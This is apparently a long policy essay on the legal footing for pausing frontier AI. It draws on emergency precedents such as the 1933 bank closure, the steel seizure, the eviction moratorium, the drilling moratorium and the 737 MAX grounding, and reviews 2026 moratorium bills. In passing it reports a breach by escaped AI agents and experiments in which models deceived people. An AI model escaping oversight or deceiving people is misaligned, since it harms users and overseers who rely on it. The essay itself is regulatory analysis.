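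The 1933 clause also approved actions that the president and the Treasury secretary had yet to take, and it had no expiration date. Its consequences far outlasted the crisis. The Treasury kept licensing member banks until 1947, when President Harry Truman declared that this was "no longer necessary." Roosevelt's emergency retained some legal force until Congress overhauled the emergency statutes in the 1970s, and the Treasury formally cancelled his bank proclamations only in 1982. The approval clause was still in the U.S. Code (2011).

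A president who paused AI development on weak authority could hope that Congress would ratify the pause, as it did for Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had unusual advantages. Banks were clearly failing, most states had already acted, and the Treasury had a bill ready. New York's leading bankers had come to accept a closure, though they insisted that the record show they had not asked for it. Officials could also decide which banks to reopen by comparing what each bank owned with what it owed. No comparable test exists for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to resume training or return to customers. A statute ratifying an AI pause would therefore also have to set the standard for ending it, or give someone the job of doing so quickly.

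### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman's steel order was meant to keep the mills running, the opposite of a pause. It still raised the same legal question, because he took control of private businesses without a statute and invited Congress to legislate afterward.

The United States was fighting in Korea, and steelworkers planned to strike at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours earlier, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning (Truman Library, 1952). He listed other courses that Congress might prefer and said the choice was "a matter for the Congress to determine." He said he would keep the mills running if Congress did nothing.

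On April 21, 1952, Truman wrote to the Senate, which was considering a ban on spending money to operate the seized steel mills. In the letter, held by the Truman Library, he said Congress "can, if it wishes, reject the course of action I have followed," but argued that it should not stop him without passing an alternative. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued. A federal judge ruled for them on April 30, an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on May 12. It ruled against Truman, six to three, on June 2, just under eight weeks after the seizure.

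Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but government lawyers conceded that Truman had not met them. The lawyers called the procedure in one statute, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also voted down a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle labor disputes.

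Black also found no authority for the seizure in the Constitution. He held that a president's command of the armed forces does not include taking private property to prevent a strike at home. The power to execute the laws did not authorize it either, because Truman was carrying out his own policy rather than one made by Congress. Making such a policy is lawmaking, a power the Constitution gives to Congress "in both good and bad times."

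Truman's offer to let Congress override him therefore did not make his order lawful. Under Black's reasoning, an order needs authority when the president issues it, and silence from Congress does not provide any. Adding a clause that an AI pause lasts "until Congress acts" would not make the pause any more lawful. The pause would stop a business instead of taking it over, but that difference would not matter, because Black objected to the president making rules for private industry. A president would have much more freedom to stop federal agencies from using a model, because that would be managing the government's own work.

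### Jackson's three categories

Black's rule was stricter than most of his colleagues wanted. Only he and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for seizing private property, according to Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson joined the result but wrote separately, and lawyers now use his opinion more than Black's. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

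- **With Congress's authorization, express or implied,** a president's power is at its greatest. Courts presume strongly that the act is valid, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
- **Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power,** the president must rely on independent constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which Congress's inaction may in practice invite the president to act, and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
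- **Against Congress's expressed or implied will,** a president's power is "at its lowest ebb." The president has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the lowest category. Congress had already passed three statutes on how the government could obtain a plant's output or deal with a dangerous strike, and Truman had chosen a method inconsistent with all of them. Jackson considered Roosevelt's bank closure different because Roosevelt had relied "expressly and solely" on a statute, even though it fitted awkwardly.

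Government lawyers would argue that a president's order to pause AI training falls in the zone of twilight. Congress has not set a policy on stopping AI systems, and Justice Harold Burton, another member of the majority, distinguished the steel dispute from an emergency in which Congress "takes no action and outlines no governmental policy."

The companies would reply that Congress has already set limits on emergency control of private business, and that a domestic AI pause would exceed them. Their best evidence might be the later history of section 5(b), the provision Roosevelt had used, which once gave presidents broad peacetime power over domestic banking. In 1977 Congress confined that provision to wartime and enacted IEEPA, which covers threats from abroad, for peacetime emergencies. Nobody was thinking about an AI pause in 1977, so this history does not prove that Congress meant to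 forbid one, but it makes Congress's silence on AI pauses harder to read as permission. The government's case would suffer more if Congress voted down a bill to create a power to order pauses, as it suffered from the 1947 vote in the steel case.

Jackson thought Congress could prepare for emergencies by passing statutes whose powers "lie dormant in normal times," and the attorney general had counted ninety-nine of them in 1939. Jackson preferred these statutes to an unwritten presidential power because people could read the limits in advance. He feared that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies," and pointed to Germany between the wars, where governments used a constitutional power to suspend rights more than 250 times in thirteen years. His reasoning supports enacting a standing emergency power over AI before anyone needs it. But he warned that a court ruling could not keep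 power with a Congress that failed to act in time.

Events after the ruling support his view. Truman gave the mills back on June 2, and the strike began the same day. On June 10 he told Congress that "the issue is squarely up to you" and asked for a seizure law. The Senate rejected his proposal, 47 to 32, according to a note in the Truman Library's text of the speech. It then voted to ask him to seek a court order against the strike under the Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 labor law that he had called unfair to the workers.

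An AI pause without a statute could end just as abruptly. If a court struck it down, developers could restart their training runs that day, and officials would have no weaker restriction to fall back on. Officials would also have spent the weeks of the pause defending it in court instead of writing the law.

### The eviction moratorium of 2020 and 2021

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from rental properties that took part in federal assistance programs or had federally backed loans. The ban expired in July, and Congress did not renew it.

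The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed a wider eviction ban, which covered residential property nationwide and carried criminal penalties. The ban was due to end on December 31, 2020, but Congress extended it for one month, and the CDC then extended it three more times, through July 2021.

The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. Its first sentence allows regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases." The second gives examples, such as inspection, fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures" that officials think necessary. The CDC reasoned that evicted tenants would move and some would carry the virus to another state.

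Landlords sued, and on May 5, 2021, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the CDC had no power to ban evictions. She put her ruling on hold while the government appealed, so the ban stayed in force. In June the Supreme Court refused to lift the hold. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed that the ban was unlawful but voted to let it continue because it had only a few weeks left. It expired on July 31, and three days later the CDC imposed a new ban limited to counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus.

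The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban on August 26, 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's page of the same title. The unsigned majority opinion first considered the statute's text, using the examples in its second sentence to interpret the first. The majority reasoned that fumigation and quarantine act on the disease directly, whereas a ban on evictions affects it only through a chain of events that may not happen.

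The majority added that the CDC would lose even if the text were ambiguous, because under the major questions doctrine Congress must grant a power this large in clearer words. The Court noted that the ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. As a rough measure of the ban's economic impact, it used the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in emergency rental assistance. The ban also intruded on landlord-tenant law, normally a matter for the states. The government could name no limit to its reading of the statute, and the Court asked whether the CDC could also require free grocery delivery to the sick or free computers for people working from home.

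Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the first sentence plainly gave the CDC the power. He pointed out that the statute undisputedly permits quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. He also argued that Congress had not objected to the CDC's reading, since Congress named section 361 when it extended the ban in December 2020.

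Breyer's last point is serious, but the majority did not accept the extension as a general approval. Congress had extended the ban for a month without endorsing the CDC's claim that it could continue the ban on its own. In 1933, by contrast, the Emergency Banking Act approved what Roosevelt had done and rewrote the statute he had relied on, so he did not need to rely on the original wording again. If Congress extends an agency's AI pause by a few weeks without saying whether the agency had the power to order it, the same dispute will return when the extension runs out.

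The CDC's case also bears on a short pause that Congress enacts itself. Suppose Congress halts large training runs for six months and then fails to agree on permanent rules. An agency that tried to continue the halt under an older law would be in the CDC's position, or a worse one, because its lawyers would have to explain why Congress had let the pause end. It would be safer to include in the original statute a power to extend the pause, with a limit on how often an official may use it.

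The Supreme Court blocked the CDC's eviction ban even though the August order limited it to counties that met certain criteria. Breyer noted that fewer than 20 percent of counties would have qualified in late June, but more than 90 percent did by the time of the ruling. A trigger that looks narrow can soon cover almost everything. A halt to two models from one company, like the one in June 2026, is a much smaller claim of power than the CDC's. A moratorium on all frontier training under an old statute would immediately invite comparison with the eviction ban.

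Still, the CDC's ban lasted for most of a year, including nearly four months after the first judgment against it in Washington. An agency can therefore keep a pause in force for months on weak authority if judges suspend their rulings during appeals. The agency's legal position is likely to weaken over time. In August the Court noted that the landlords' losses had grown, that the government had gained three more months to distribute rental aid, and that Congress had not legislated despite knowing it would almost certainly need to.

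### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 President Donald Trump declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), again by six to three.

IEEPA lets a president "regulate" importation, and the government argued that tariffs regulate imports. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress has delegated that power to presidents, it has used words such as "duty" and has usually limited the rate or duration. IEEPA contains no such words, and no president had used it for tariffs before in its almost fifty years.

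Six justices agreed on that much, but only three of them, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. In that part of his opinion, Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes. He quoted Robert Jackson's warning about emergency powers and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The Court therefore did not hold that every emergency order of great importance needs clear authorization.

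The main holding weakens the case for an AI pause under IEEPA less than it might seem to. The act's listed powers include "block," "prevent" and "prohibit," which the Court contrasted with taxation. It cited presidents' use of the act to stop diamond imports from rebels in Sierra Leone and to bar dealings with people threatening the Middle East peace process. An order prohibiting foreign customers from using a model would resemble those measures far more than a tariff, though the act's other limits would still apply. A fee on foreign use of American models would be much harder to defend after the ruling because it would raise revenue.

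The votes suggest that a purely domestic moratorium would be harder to defend in court than one tied to foreign affairs. Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, all still on the Court in February 2026, had demanded clear authorization for a domestic moratorium when they ruled against the CDC. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented in the tariff case, and their dissent would have exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine, which requires such authorization. That gives a president a legal reason to present an AI pause as a response to a foreign threat, as the Commerce Department did in June, even if the danger comes from a laboratory in California.

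## Two industry-wide safety pauses: deepwater drilling in 2010 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

The CDC lost because the Supreme Court did not think its statute covered evictions. An agency whose statute plainly allows it to halt an activity is in a better position, but it still has to justify each halt. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Both acted after accidents, under existing safety laws and before anyone had established the causes. A judge blocked the drilling order after 25 days, while the grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA itself lifted it.

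### The drilling moratorium and the Hornbeck ruling

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig sank, and oil flowed from the well for almost three months. President Barack Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to recommend new safety measures. On May 28, the day after releasing his report, Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze applications to drill others, but wells already producing oil could keep operating.

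The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs oil leases in federal waters, allows the suspension of activities that threaten "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose vessels served nearly all the operators of the 33 wells, sued on June 7, and about 40 other companies joined the suit. They argued that Salazar had exceeded his power under the act and had not adequately explained his decision, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

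Judge Martin Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, ruled for the companies on the second argument and issued a preliminary injunction on June 22. A court reviewing an agency's explanation asks only whether the agency connected its decision to the facts, not whether the decision was wise. Feldman found no such connection between what Salazar had learned about one BP rig and a halt to all the others. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. Salazar's report did not analyze the danger from the other rigs, most of which had passed a government inspection since the explosion. It associated greater risk with drilling beyond 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500 feet. Salazar also did not appear to have considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety rules.

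The report had also misrepresented its expert support. It said that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month moratorium, according to Judge Leslie Southwick's appeals court opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). The draft they saw had proposed a narrower pause on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

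Feldman's reasoning was weaker when he dismissed the equipment tests in the government's record. A blowout preventer contains shear rams, blades that cut through the drill pipe to seal a well in an emergency. In one study the rams failed on three of the six rigs tested, and in a follow-up they failed on 7.5 percent of 214 pipe samples. The samples were small, but other rigs relied on the same safety device. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) also criticized Feldman for ignoring the emergency and giving little weight to Congress's express wish that officials suspend drilling when necessary.

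### The second order and the contempt ruling

Salazar announced on the day of the injunction that he would issue a new order. On July 12 he withdrew the May order and replaced it with one that Southwick called the same "in scope and substance." The new order had a fuller explanation and much more supporting evidence, and it defined the suspended operations by their type of blowout preventer instead of by depth.

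Salazar now gave three reasons for the suspension. Regulators needed time to put new safety measures in place, and the industry needed time to work out how to contain a runaway well in deep water. The third reason was that all the available spill-response equipment was already in use at BP's well, so none would have been free if a second well had blown out that summer. This was the best answer to Feldman, because it applied to every rig, however well its operator ran it.

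No court decided whether the July order was lawful. Feldman doubted that the 6,000 additional pages showed new deliberation, but the lawsuit before him challenged the May order. Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early.

Feldman later held the department in contempt for its "determined disregard" of his injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. In April 2013 a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, reversed him. Southwick reasoned that the injunction had barred enforcement of the May order but had not forbidden a new order, even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that this approach could encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC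 v. Jewell* (2013).

Southwick added that if Feldman had found that the moratorium exceeded the department's statutory authority, "this would be a very different case." An agency can rewrite a poor explanation in three weeks, but if it lacks authority, it has to wait for Congress to grant it. An official who has to act quickly against an AI system should therefore focus more on choosing the right statute than on perfecting the first memorandum.

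The companies' victory also did little to restart drilling. Six days after the ruling, an Interior official told industry representatives that a second moratorium was coming, and one of them took this as a warning not to spend money on resuming work. When the department asked the Fifth Circuit to suspend the injunction, the court refused because nobody had shown that drilling was about to restart. Announcing a second pause might work less well on an AI developer, which can resume a training run from its last saved weights without moving ships or crews.

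### What the moratorium cost

One law review account puts the losses at about 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs and reports that permits fell by about 71 percent. Both numbers probably come from an industry study by Quest Offshore, where neither measures the effect of the moratorium. MarineLink reports that Quest counted more than 60,000 jobs lost in the Gulf states since 2008, two years before the moratorium, and partly blamed the poor economy. OE Digital's *Gulf rebound* gives 71 percent as the possible increase in Gulf offshore spending from 2010 to 2013 if regulators approved permits faster.

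A federal interagency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), compared earlier forecasts, which ranged from 10,000 to 46,000 lost jobs. Some forecasts covered only Louisiana, and others covered the whole Gulf Coast. The report itself estimated a temporary loss of up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs across the Gulf Coast.

The report's estimate was lower partly because it had newer information. Earlier studies assumed that companies would dismiss almost all their rig workers, but most companies kept their crews because skilled workers are expensive to replace. The report estimated that rig employment averaged about 2,000 below its previous level of 9,700. On September 10, 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf.

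The rest of the gap came from an assumption about the multiplier, which economists use to estimate how many other jobs disappear when an industry spends less. The federal economists judged that a temporary halt, with cleanup money entering the region, would have only 40 to 60 percent of the usual effect. Without that discount, their method would have given almost 20,000 lost jobs. They admitted that they did not know the right percentage, and they worked for the government that had ordered the moratorium. But the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010), which opposed the halt, forecast a loss of 8,169 Gulf jobs, at the bottom of the federal range.

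In a 2014 study, the economist Joseph Aldy estimated changes in employment and wages along the coast and found that both had risen, on balance, in Louisiana's oil-dependent parishes. The moratorium could still have reduced employment, because Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium. BP spent more than $8 billion on the response and cleanup during the moratorium's first three months, while the interagency report estimated the fall in drilling spending at about $1 billion. Employment totals also omit some of the damage. In 2012, OMSA, a trade association for offshore vessel operators, gave Congress evidence of shorter working hours, depleted savings and companies moving work out of the region.

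Some of the economic harm came after the moratorium ended. To get a drilling permit, companies had to comply with new safety rules the government had issued on September 30, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an archived chapter of the presidential oil spill commission's report. Hart Energy describes a study by the research firm IHS that found a growing backlog and a sharp drop in approvals over the next six months. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2011) reported that 14 permits were issued for new deepwater production wells in the year after the moratorium and that 10 of the 33 affected rigs had left the Gulf. The article argued the industry's case, but its account fits what operators had told the federal economists, that they could not keep idle rigs and crews through a longer halt. An AI pause could cause similar delayed harm if developers then needed approval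 from an office that had never approved a model.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA had already warned in November 2018 that a faulty sensor reading, which might explain the first crash, could force the aircraft into a dive. Business Jet Traveler identifies the software involved as MCAS, which Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it behaved near a stall.

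After the second crash, the FAA at first kept vouching for the aircraft while regulators in dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). On March 13, Boeing recommended grounding the aircraft, and the FAA ordered it the same day.

The FAA relied on 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), which lets its administrator issue an order with immediate effect after determining that an air-safety emergency requires one. The agency must then immediately begin a proceeding on the emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order may ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days.

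The FAA's order, published in the Federal Register as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited wreckage from the Ethiopian crash that revealed the aircraft's configuration just after takeoff, along with refined satellite data on its flight path. Together these showed similarities to the Lion Air crash that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause," though the FAA did not claim to know the cause. It also noted that the two models in the MAX series had nearly identical designs.

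The ban covered MAX flights by US airlines anywhere and by anyone in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, and could issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes, which was necessary before the ban could be lifted.

Investigators eventually established that the two crashes had a common cause. In August 2020 the FAA proposed an airworthiness directive, a rule that requires owners to correct an unsafe condition, and invited public comment. It approved Boeing's amended design on November 17 and issued the final directive the next day. Airlines had to install new flight-control and display software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and complete a test flight. The new software compared readings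 from two of those sensors, whereas the original MCAS had relied on one. Airlines also had to give their pilots new training.

*Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2020) explains that the FAA lifted the grounding in stages, starting on November 18. The ban ended immediately for new aircraft built to the amended design. For the existing US fleet, it continued until the directive barring unrepaired aircraft from flying took legal effect on publication, which left no gap in which those aircraft could fly.

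### Why the grounding was easier to defend

Both industries already had licensing systems. An aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, and an oil company needs a lease and a drilling permit, so each regulator had the legal power to interrupt the activity and some knowledge of it. The drilling regulator was less credible. Even Feldman accepted that a rig's compliance with federal rules might mean little if the agency inspecting it was corrupt or incompetent.

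The FAA's order covered a better-defined class than the drilling moratorium did, because aircraft of one model share a design, while the 33 rigs had different operators, equipment and safety records. This difference weakens the analogy that the attorney David Guest drew in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, where he argued that halting drilling was like grounding a fleet of 747s after one crashed. The July drilling order was closer to the aviation model because it focused on blowout preventers, a type of equipment that the suspended operations had in common.

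The FAA also had two similar accidents within five months, both involving the type of aircraft it grounded, whereas Salazar had one blowout and a general account of why deep water is risky. Neither agency knew the cause when it acted, so the case for each pause depended on how well the agency could explain why the danger extended to everything it stopped.

The exit conditions differed too. Under the May drilling order, operators could only wait six months to resume work. The July order allowed an earlier end if officials resolved the safety, containment and response problems well enough to ensure "an acceptable margin of safety," but no operator could meet that condition alone. The FAA's original order was hardly more precise. It had no end date, and the ban would end when it was "no longer necessary" to address the emergency. The later airworthiness directive set a precise condition, a list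 of repairs that an airline could complete one aircraft at a time. The FAA could write that list because it already had standards for judging whether an aircraft design was safe.

However, the grounding was a weaker legal test than its length suggests. Boeing, which had the most to lose and the best reason to sue, had asked for the suspension. Much of the world had already banned the aircraft, so winning in an American court would have been worth less to an airline that flew abroad. The drilling companies had no comparable reason to accept their moratorium.

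### What a frontier AI pause would lack

A federal official who paused frontier AI today could define which models the pause covered fairly easily, at least for a narrow order. Halting Fable and Mythos together resembled grounding the two versions of the MAX. Halting every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be more like stopping all drilling beyond 500 feet. An agency would have to explain why the danger begins at that number and why a developer with a good record should stop too. Congress could set the threshold in a statute without giving the reasoned explanation that Feldman demanded from Salazar.

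Evidence that applies to a whole class of AI models would be harder to get. Air-crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight data, but after an AI incident the developer holds most of the records, and no federal law gives an independent investigator access to them. Officials can infer little about another company's model from the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents alone. A wider pause would be easier to defend if officials could identify a weakness shared by all the developers, such as the lack of a reliable way to detect escaped agents. Salazar made a similar point about spill equipment.

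Commerce did not have to meet this standard in June 2026, because the export statute is exempt from the kind of review Feldman applied. If a new AI law allowed ordinary court review, a poorly explained pause could face the same challenge as the May drilling order.

The largest gap is the lack of a licensing system, because it also makes it hard to prove that a problem has been fixed. The United States does not certify frontier models, so an agency would have no approved design or established safety standard to compare a modified model with. Perez sees the staged restoration of Anthropic's models as a structured reopening based on evidence. Anthropic could show that its new classifier blocked the technique Amazon had reported, much as Boeing could show that it had corrected MCAS. If officials paused AI because models in general were becoming too capable, there would be no single defect to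 correct. Officials would have to decide during the pause what developers must prove, and a developer whose training run had been halted would have to prove it about a model that did not yet exist.

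## Bills and local laws that pause first and set rules later

Two 2026 bills in Congress would pause work on AI before permanent rules exist. One would stop data-center construction until Congress passes a list of laws, and the other would stop work on advanced models until a new federal department writes rules. Congress has passed neither. Towns and counties have been imposing temporary bans on data centers under ordinary zoning law. The bills and the local bans differ most in what happens if permanent rules are never adopted.

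### The data-center moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, planned a companion bill in the House. The bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center" from the day it became law.

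The bill defines such a center as the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. A site must also meet one of two tests. The first covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale," which the bill does not define. The second covers any site, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on its components.

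Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and far less than the largest AI sites use. An inspector can apply the hardware test to a building without knowing what its computers will run, so an owner cannot avoid the moratorium by promising to use the site for something else. The test could also cover scientific supercomputers, some of which draw more than 20 megawatts and use liquid cooling. The bill has no exemption for them and no procedure for granting one.

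The bill also leaves "upgrading" undefined, and the moratorium's effect would depend heavily on what the word covers. If replacing old processors with faster ones counts, the moratorium would start to limit computing power within months. If only expanding the building or its power supply counts, developers could keep adding capacity inside their existing data centers.

The bill would pause data center construction, but it would not halt a model that is already running or stop a developer from training a new one in an existing data center. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) calls the measure "a reasonable pause to the development of AI," but a company that already has enough computing power for its next model could train and release it during the moratorium.

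### How the construction moratorium would end

The moratorium would last until Congress enacted one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective
- the economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public
- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and do create union jobs
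- affected communities can approve or reject a data center

S. 4214 would also require one of those laws to end the moratorium expressly. Without that requirement, if Congress passed a modest approval scheme for AI products, a company with a half-finished data center might claim that Congress had done what it promised and that construction could resume.

The list would not bind a later Congress, however, which could repeal the moratorium with a single sentence in a new law even if lawmakers had done nothing on the list. Its force would be political, since supporters could cite it whenever someone proposed lifting the moratorium after doing less than the list requires.

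Only the first item concerns the safety of AI models. Congress could agree on strict safety approval but deadlock over union labor or the sharing of wealth, and construction would stay frozen for reasons unrelated to safety. A narrower list would be easier to satisfy, but it would probably attract fewer supporters. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that more than 200 advocacy groups asked Congress for a data-center moratorium in December 2025, citing electricity bills and the climate.

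The bill pairs the moratorium with an export ban meant to keep construction from moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training and deploying models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that meet the whole list, and the United States would not qualify either on the day the bill took effect. The bill would therefore ban American exports of AI hardware to almost every country, allies as well as China. The export ban would also outlast the moratorium at home, because each country would stay cut off until it passed comparable laws.

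Enforcement is the least developed part of S. 4214. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for illegal construction. The permit condition would also have limited reach, because local governments issue most building permits. However, a building site is hard to hide, and the government could ask a court to stop the work.

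### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's second bill deals with the models themselves. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and temporarily pause advanced AI.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks and systems that someone could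 easily modify to do so. Accounts of the introduced bill mention only exceeding human performance, not matching it.

Dropping "match" would take human-level AI out of the first definition. But current models already do many cognitive tasks better than most people, so a court would still need to know which humans to compare them with and how to count the tasks. A prosecutor would find it very hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model met the definition. The second definition is weak because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

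The sponsors partly address this with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which evaluators can test for. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar described the bill as banning systems with these abilities, but Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in experiments, so a ban on that trait could reach products already on sale.

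### What the pause on advanced AI would cover

The pause uses a simpler test, which counts a system as advanced if it was trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold common in US bills. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and let the energy secretary propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Sanders and Casar threshold would therefore stop new models on the scale of GPT-4, as well as those at the frontier.

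A low threshold makes some sense in an emergency because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a company could train just below a higher threshold. But the pause would also stop smaller companies whose models are well behind the frontier and pose little new danger. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

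The penalties are much harsher than anything in S. 4214. An individual who violated or tried to evade the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their September 3 summary also calls for a "corporate death penalty," the forced dissolution of a company. Penalties this severe make clear drafting more important. Repairing a safety flaw may require retraining part of a model, and the bill should specify whether that is a crime. The FAA allowed test flights during the 737 MAX grounding for a similar reason.

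*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the pause as holding companies to their promises to stop if they could not operate safely. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong." Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

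### An exit that depends on a new department

The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it to the public.

Ending the pause this way does not require a second act of Congress, which is an advantage over S. 4214. But the length of the pause would depend on how fast the government can build a new department. Before the department could finish writing rules, the president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm that person, Congress would have to provide money, and the department would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well.

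The Senate can take years to confirm the head of a new agency. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but Senate Republicans who wanted to change its structure blocked a vote on its director, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a similar delay would keep the pause in force. Senators who favored the pause could prolong it by holding up a nominee or the department's budget.

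A president could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly, adopting minimal rules and declaring the department ready, or prolong it by leaving posts vacant. Many long-established agencies would not qualify as "fully staffed". Companies could ask a court to order the department to stop delaying, but judges are usually reluctant to set an agency's timetable. A firmer condition for ending the pause would name the rules the department must issue and set a deadline for issuing them.

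### Sanders's emergency declaration and the next Congress

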